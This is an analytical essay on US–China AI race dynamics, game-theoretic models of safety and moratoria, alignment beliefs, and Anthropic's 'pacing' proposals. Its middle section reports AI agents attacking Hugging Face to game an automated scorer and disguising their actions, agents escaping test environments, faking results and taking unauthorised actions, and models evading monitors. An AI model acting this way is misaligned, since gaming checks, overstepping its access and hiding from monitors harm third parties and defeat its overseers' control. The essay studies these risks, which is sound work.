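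Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ / e, so the leader sets s to Δ / e, or to 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

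The earlier value of 0.2 for an authoritarian win corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. With that much enmity, a leader that was 0.4 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.5, giving an even chance of disaster, while one that was 0.8 ahead could be completely safe. This supports the argument for the entente that a larger lead allows more caution, but reducing enmity to 0.4 would make a leader that was only 0.4 ahead just as safe.

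More teams usually make things worse, and so does more information. The next table applies the formulas to teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities can add up to twice as much speed as dropping all precautions would.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
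| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

A team has no particular reason to think that cutting corners on safety will decide the race unless it knows something about where the teams stand, for example that it leads and a rival is close behind. With two teams and full information, halving the enmity between them would reduce the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model of two states, a number m measures how decisive a small advantage is, and the chance that state i beats state j depends on the difference between their scores, k_i and k_j:

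1 / (1 + e^(−m × (k_i − k_j)))

In this formula, e is the constant of about 2.718, not enmity. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting a few corners is then more likely to decide the result.

Adding luck to the model changes the finding about information. When states can see each other's capabilities, those with very different capabilities compete less, while those with similar capabilities cut safety sharply. In one simulation with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

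Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Their example of a close public contest is the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik led Washington to give its own satellite programme higher priority. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues could probably have found other cases that fit it too.

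The effect of publishing AI capabilities on the United States and China would depend on how close superintelligence is. If progress is still uncertain, openness might calm a laggard that overestimates its rival's progress, but it might set off a faster race if recursive self-improvement makes every month matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a democracy racing an autocracy that cares less about disasters chooses less safety than one racing another democracy. If the United States led, it could therefore become less careful because it expected China to be careless.

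A large lead may not make the race safer, because it can make the follower desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a larger lead increased the risk when enmity was high and reduced it when enmity was low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their paper on risky technology races, a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The entente would therefore need to combine its lead with some reassurance for China.

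### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence includes most of these factors. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing carries none. A pausing state still works towards superintelligence, but as safely as possible. The model also includes the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, and uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Its most important variable is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win.

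For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the formulas give these results:

| Harm from losing control | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times the benefit of winning | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if each expects the other to pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

The middle row is a stag hunt. If second place is worth 30% of winning instead of nothing, the range for this case becomes 0.8 to 5.9. More uncertainty about who would win a sprint also makes pausing more attractive.

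Roussel and colleagues chose a 15% risk of losing control after looking at surveys of AI researchers, but the level of risk makes a large difference. With a 5% risk, two equal states could agree to pause only if they thought losing control was at least 2.9 times as bad as winning was good. With a 50% risk, they could agree to pause if they thought losing control was any worse than coming second. A state that believes alignment is hard can therefore prefer a moratorium without caring very much about catastrophe.

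A lead can make a moratorium less or more reliable, depending on how large the harm is. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. Once the harm is above about 1.4, it is willing to pause even if its rival races. But the laggard could raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it joins the pause only when the harm is above 3.6. Between those two levels, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause, and the leader doesn't need to trust its rival to do so.

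They argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, though they accept that competition still dominates. Much of their evidence comes from American opinion polls, statements by AI researchers, and safety institutes in the United States and friendly countries. This evidence shows little about how much the Chinese government fears losing control, which matters because the model requires both governments to fear it.

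*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which companies rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Greater catastrophic risk can enlarge this region when the winner takes nearly everything and each company expects the other to go ahead. A disaster would hurt a company that waited as much as one that didn't, so the danger gives neither a reason to wait. This implies that frightening both sides won't help if neither believes the other will stop.

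### Racing against a moving safety threshold

Most of these models treat the race as a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two companies that can speed up or stop at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the most capable AI is beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

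A company's profits grow at a rate of α with its own progress and shrink at a rate of β with its rival's, while safety research moves at a fraction g of top speed. If the two companies start level with each other and with safety research, they can sustain pacing only if the disaster rate, adjusted for how it rises during a race, is at least (1 − g) × (α − β), which is how much faster profits would grow if both raced. Always racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g) × α. This threshold is higher because a company deciding alone ignores the harm it does to its rival. Between the two thresholds, the companies could end up either racing or pacing. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

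Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier, because it lowers both boundaries. But if safety research starts too far behind, a leading company may never wait for it, because waiting means giving up too much growth while the existing AI remains dangerous. Greater danger therefore doesn't always make companies more careful. Governments might behave differently, since they have more to lose than profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider harm would also find pacing easier.

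They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because companies here can respond to what they see. If cheating takes six months to detect and safety research moves at half of top speed, a company that cheats can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten that delay. Information about capabilities may therefore make an uncontrolled race more dangerous but an agreement easier to keep.

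### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can always be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, and Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes the risk. Neither model can represent Yudkowsky and Soares's view that even a careful developer with no competitors would fail using today's methods. On that view, a pause would have to stop countries from building superintelligence until someone found better methods. Fudenberg and Koh let safety fall behind, but a pause in their model can't shift researchers or computing power into alignment work, even though that shift is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

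The models also end too early. Roussel and colleagues assume the race is over once one state builds superintelligence, but acknowledge that the loser might carry on. China could still build an unsafe system a few months after the United States built a safe one, unless the United States could prevent this or help China make its system safe. None of these models includes the possibility of the laggard attacking the leader's data centres, which could make a large lead more dangerous than the results suggest.

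Governments are not single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to think about the next election, which might come before a pause had any visible benefit. An AI company might lose its best researchers or go bankrupt during a pause that was good for the country.

Finally, the two governments may disagree about the risk. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and the United States puts the chance of losing control at 20% while China puts it at 2%, the United States is in a stag hunt and would hold back if China did, but China thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race either way. Better inspections wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that China was still racing, and the best American response would then be to build too.

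## How far beliefs about alignment explain who takes which side

By late 2026, people who wanted democracies to lead in AI and people who wanted countries to limit it jointly were reading the same evidence about alignment. Nearly all of that evidence concerned AI well short of superintelligence, which left both sides plenty of room to interpret it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most alarming evidence came from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). The investigation concentrated on a single week and left out earlier incidents and a later one that hit OpenAI's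 own infrastructure.

OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of those worked together on the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board in less than a week. Most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. They already had a general way of getting the answers, but thought the scorer would check how they had got them. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had expected to find that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Some attackers accepted failure on their own task so that the others could learn something, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had disguised one of its actions.

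The hopeful reading is that these agents were trying to pass a test, and that people could read their messages afterwards and work out why they acted as they did. One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since hiding information may simply help a system that is trying very hard to complete its task. Developers can change what they reward. OpenAI's later model Astra never went beyond its permitted target in the company's own test.

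But the agents were mostly trying to deceive a program, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to deceive people. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover, and expected agents to be able to keep a rogue deployment going inside an AI company within another six months. In their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) add that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, well before the company told the public. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

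"More than halfway" is one investigator's impression, and nobody knows how to measure that distance. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can train badly misaligned agents and fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about how long a reliable fix would take, which is what matters for choosing a strategy.

### Outside reviews and weaker oversight

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It also listed ways it could be wrong, for example if abilities change suddenly as models grow or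 if models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing.

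METR had far more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A supporter of the entente can reasonably conclude from this that there was no emergency in July and that some time remained. But if the main protection is that models have limited ability, further progress will remove it. Optimism therefore depends on alignment and safeguards improving before then, and these reviews contain little evidence that they will.

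Oversight could make up for imperfect alignment if people could reliably catch an agent before it did harm. Developers often have one model monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

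The sandbox result measures whether models can escape when told to, not whether they would try to without being told. It is still a problem for plans such as Aschenbrenner's, in which people monitor AI systems while those systems do the alignment research. Such a plan has to succeed while the monitoring still works, and a larger lead over China wouldn't extend that period.

### What researchers at the companies think

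Both sides can quote Hubinger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted as evhub (2025), he said he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Ten months later he said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for superintelligence. These views are compatible if today's methods stop working once people can no longer check the results.

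Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. He said better grading of models' work should help for the next few generations. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving.

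An OpenAI researcher is more pessimistic than Amodei about what more time would achieve. The researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how they would behave unobserved, and that future models will increasingly seem aligned even when they aren't. If this is right, a year or two of extra testing would give much less reassurance than Amodei expects. The argument may be too pessimistic, because researchers could find ways to inspect a model that don't depend on fooling it.

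Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on the test. People who read the same results can therefore disagree widely without either side making an obvious mistake.

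### Who believes what

The table compares several prominent people's judgements of the danger with the strategies they favour.

| Person | Judgement of alignment or the risk | Preferred strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Optimistic about the technical problem, but thinks people are counting too much on luck | An American victory, then a ban on rival projects |
| Dario Amodei | Good odds if people act decisively and carefully | A democratic lead, now with slower progress |
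| Paul Christiano | No current approach has better than even odds | A pause in algorithmic progress until companies can protect their models and research |
| Max Tegmark | AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it | Each country stops its own companies, then both press others to stop |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Almost no chance of success with today's methods | Aggressive government action to prevent superintelligence |

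The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that beliefs about alignment drive the choice. The two most hopeful people want to win the race, and those who think control is nearly impossible want everyone to stop.

Christiano is harder to place. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he now puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%. That is as high as Hubinger's lower bound for a whole decade, although Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Yet part of Christiano's case for a pause is about staying ahead of China. He fears that China could steal a superintelligence while it was rapidly improving, and that American companies would then be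 unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Supporters of either the entente or a joint limit could accept that argument.

### What the probabilities measure

A person's stated chance of catastrophe is a poor measure of how hard they think alignment is, because it also depends on how soon they expect dangerous AI. Christiano's figures allow a rough separation. Patel reports that he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. If his 10% estimate rests on the same assumptions, and a takeover requires such a system, then he thinks a takeover has about a 30% chance if the system arrives in that time:

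10% ÷ 33% ≈ 30%

A person could also say 10% because they gave such a system only a 10% chance of arriving that year but thought a takeover was certain once it existed. The two people would disagree completely about alignment.

Over three years, Christiano's estimate rises to nearly 50% if the companies don't take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A constant risk of 10% a year would give only 27%, so he seems to expect the danger to grow quickly.

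People may also adjust the probability of catastrophe they state to suit their audience. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, which he considered a reasonable number. On another occasion he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. A researcher sorting people by their published probabilities could put Hinton in the low group or the high group, depending on which estimate they used.

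### People who don't fit

Mowshowitz is pessimistic about alignment and supports chip controls. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he counts Anthropic's support for export controls among the things it has done for safety that substantially hurt its own interests, but he judges its safety culture inadequate. Since people on both sides can support chip controls, a person's view of the controls is poor evidence of which side they are on.

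Other people want coordination without being especially pessimistic. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner has an 85% chance of keeping control, yet they still argue that a moratorium could suit both countries. Much of Rendall and colleagues' case rests on the danger of war. People who fear concentrated power may want a joint limit because they are optimistic about alignment, since AI that is better aligned is more useful to someone who wants to seize power. Katzke and Futerman share that fear, but they don't estimate the risk of losing control, so they can't be counted as optimists.

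A pessimist may also think no deal is possible, as in the case one of Tegmark's commenters put to him, where China is determined to build AGI. Believing in the danger doesn't help such a person choose between racing and coordinating, since racing would probably end in disaster and coordination isn't available. They might work on security, persuasion or a pause at home instead.

People can agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do, as Jacob Coxon and Hubinger did. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Axios reported that he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. They disagreed about whether a careful developer was doing any good by staying in the race. Mowshowitz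 connects that question to how hard alignment is. He thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes its methods can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problem goes well beyond those methods.

### Survey evidence

A dozen well-known people are a poor sample. They are often well known because they argue for a clear position, which probably makes belief and strategy look more closely linked than they are among other researchers.

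The survey of thousands of AI researchers that Smith cites avoids this problem. Its average risk estimate was well above the median, so a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. But Smith's figures don't show whether that minority was more likely to want an agreement with China, and they measure overall risk rather than the difficulty of alignment.

A better test would be to ask the same people how likely alignment is to succeed in a race, how likely it is to succeed with ten more years, whether China would keep an agreement, and which strategy they prefer. Researchers could then compare people who agree about China but disagree about alignment. Without that comparison, a link between pessimism about alignment and support for a ban might come entirely from pessimists trusting China more, or from some other difference between the groups.

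### Prediction, justification and cause

Beliefs about alignment predict people's strategies quite well at the extremes. Someone who thinks developers have almost no chance of aligning advanced AI is very unlikely to want the United States to build it first. These beliefs are much less predictive among people who see a serious but uncertain danger. Amodei, Christiano, and Roussel and colleagues are all in this group, but they recommend different strategies.

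Whether such beliefs justify a strategy is a separate question. In the worked comparison above, changing the difficulty of alignment alone could change the best choice, but only because the deal had some chance of holding and the extra time helped. The OpenAI researcher's argument gives a reason to doubt that extra time helps. If tests are about to become uninformative, a short pause for more testing has little value, and pessimism about alignment is a reason for a limit that lasts until someone finds a better method.

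It is harder still to show that beliefs about alignment cause people to choose a side. The best evidence comes from people who changed their minds. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. When he announced his new view, he cited rapid progress and the continued difficulty of alignment, and by November he was calling for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI's faster progress and the Hugging Face incident were the two things that had convinced him to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

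In both cases, the order of events is consistent with beliefs about alignment causing the change in position. But both men had also come to expect dangerous AI sooner, so it is unclear how much of the change came from those beliefs. Amodei also didn't change sides. He still wants democracies to keep their lead, but he revised his view of how fast they should go.

People's views on policy can also influence their beliefs about alignment. In January, Amodei criticised some earlier voices on AI risk for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Wanting strong evidence before accepting a drastic policy is reasonable, but it means that two people who dislike a ban to different degrees can disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident is enough to justify one. Where people work and what role they hold could also explain the pattern, since they may join an organisation because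 they share its strategy or come to share the strategy because they work there.

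## Pacing: slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei calls his new position pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A pause stops development for a limited time or until others meet some condition. A halt has no restart date, and a ban makes the work illegal. In practice the terms overlap, because a company can pause one training run or one release while the rest of its research continues. So far, pacing has mostly meant small pauses of this kind.

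### From an option to a plan

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the report said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up. The headline of CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) went further, but Anthropic did not offer to stop by itself. As the article explains, Anthropic thought a real pause would need major AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check.

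Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before the report came out. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports from the same month that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Both facts make it easier for people in Beijing to doubt that Anthropic is a neutral advocate of restraint, though neither makes the report's argument wrong.

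On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which started from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it had 1,224 signatures at first and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A few days later Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The letter asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to have these tools in case slowing AI down ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) described it in *More than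 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models at the time.

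### What Amodei proposed in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for an actual slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development had changed Amodei's mind. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own failure.

He did not support a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called for one in an open letter. He still thinks the proposal made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, provide plenty of material for studying how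 AI goes wrong.

This is a good reason to think a month of alignment research is more useful now than it was then, but a weaker reason for not slowing down earlier. Waiting until models are worth studying also means waiting until they can do damage. Amodei also argues that pacing gives the public more time to decide how it wants AI to be used, and a slowdown in 2023 would have done that too. Governments could have spent the time on laws and inspection methods, which they now have to develop in a hurry.

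Amodei mainly argues that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says they are needed because, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario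 Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

Evaluators also make the later steps more credible, since a company is more likely to slow down if it expects to find out when a competitor doesn't. But this depends largely on what evaluators are allowed to publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October study showed.

**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to slow AI development could look very similar.

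**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the American government to raise pacing at its talks with China that month. It suggested starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

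### The lead as a budget

Pacing means the democracies use their lead over China to slow down and work on safety. If China is seven months behind, American companies can delay their own progress by seven months before China catches up.

A lead gives the United States the same amount of extra time for safety work whether it slows down or stops completely. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, both countries would normally progress at the same speed, and the United States slows to half of that. The gap closes by half a month's progress each month, so the lead lasts 14 months. In that time the United States makes seven months of normal progress, so it gains seven months for safety work. Stopping completely for seven months would gain the same amount.

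The budget grows only if China slows down too. If L is the lead in months, and f and g are the speeds of the United States and China as fractions of normal, the time gained before the lead runs out is:

L × (1 − f) / (g − f)

With a seven-month lead and the United States at half speed, this gives:

| China's speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 months | 7 months |
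| 80% of normal | 23 months | 12 months |
| 65% of normal | 47 months | 23 months |
| 50% of normal | It never runs out | No limit from the lead |

So with the present average lead, the US can take an extra year or two only if China slows by about 20 to 35%. An agreement, which is the third step, could slow China, and so could export controls, which Amodei wants to keep while negotiating. China could also slow without either if its companies advance largely by copying American models.

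The calculation is crude because it treats progress as steady, while recursive self-improvement could let a follower close the last few months of the gap very quickly. It also allows the United States to use up its whole lead, which Amodei doesn't want. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That can be true of commercial advantage if all the American companies slow down together, but the national lead would shrink unless China slowed down as much as they did. If the United States insisted on staying three months ahead and China didn't slow at all, a seven-month lead would give companies only four extra months.

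A single company can slow down even less without losing its lead, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Pacing therefore depends on companies in the democracies coordinating with each other, however strict the controls on China are.

### When the budget runs out

Pacing may be enough if alignment needs another four months. But if it needs five years, the United States will have used up its lead and still have systems it can't trust, and it will have little to bargain with if it wants China to wait. Amodei's remark that the steps need not come in order therefore matters, because coordination with China is listed last and pacing is much safer if talks begin while the United States still has a lead.

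In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. These two commitments don't settle what Anthropic would do in the more likely case, in which it still thinks it can make AI safe, hasn't yet done so, and sees a Chinese developer catching up.

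In the November essay, Amodei proposes a law that could settle the question. It would set capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of a model without matching gains in safety and security. While the lead lasts, this safety limit has the same effect as a limit based on the lead. Once the lead is gone, the safety limit would still require companies to stay where they are, even though a limit based on the lead would have them go ahead. The government would then have to decide whether to enforce the law while China was overtaking the US, and supporters of a joint limit would say that this is the only time the law would really matter.

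### What companies have done since

The heads of several rival companies quickly backed the September essay. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman calling evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington dismissed the proposal as a hoax. The American government later became more sympathetic. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, and that Anthropic's evaluators have started work.

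On 30 November, Amodei announced several further measures at Anthropic, which Parekh summarises:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it straight away.
- Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment. Amodei says no incident caused the delay.
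- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more.
- It will not put new frontier models on general release until it has better filters against misuse.

Amodei calls these experiments, not permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait could become longer. OpenAI joined the call for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

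Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so stopping all work for that long would use up a substantial part of it. But Anthropic is delaying only one stage of one model, and its competitors are still free to carry on. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

Amodei also proposed much stricter legal requirements for every company at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as releases, whereas in June he had proposed only a power to block deployment. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend that wait substantially.

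### Whether slowing helps China

The most common objection to pacing is that every month of American delay helps China. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't applies equally to slowing down. Bauschard, who rejects much of Amodei's account of the race, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter an attack.

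According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered in November that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The answer is convincing for precautions that delay progress by weeks, but it gets weaker as the total delay approaches the length of the lead. A legally required wait of 90 days for each new generation of models would reach that length after two or three generations if it delayed all progress.

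How much a slowdown helps China also depends on what American companies slow down. Delaying a training run lets Chinese developers catch up, but delaying a public release could widen the American lead, because Chinese developers can't train on the output of a model they can't use. A pause of either kind by Anthropic alone would reduce that lead very little, since OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. For the same reason, it would do little to slow frontier development unless others followed.

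### Whether it slows anything down enough

People who want a joint limit tend to think Amodei is proposing far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85.

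Häggström supposes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is in the range of Amodei's extra year or two. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, and Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

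Häggström's main complaint is moral. Amodei would like the longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors have to as well, and Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This is persuasive if the company's own work is what brings the disaster closer. But if competitors would reach the same point a few months later, stopping would delay the disaster by only those months, and the company would lose its influence over what its competitors do next.

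Amodei calls that influence the "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that others copy its practices. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz agrees that the effect is real but considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is drawing its competitors towards superintelligence and towards a standard that won't keep anyone safe.

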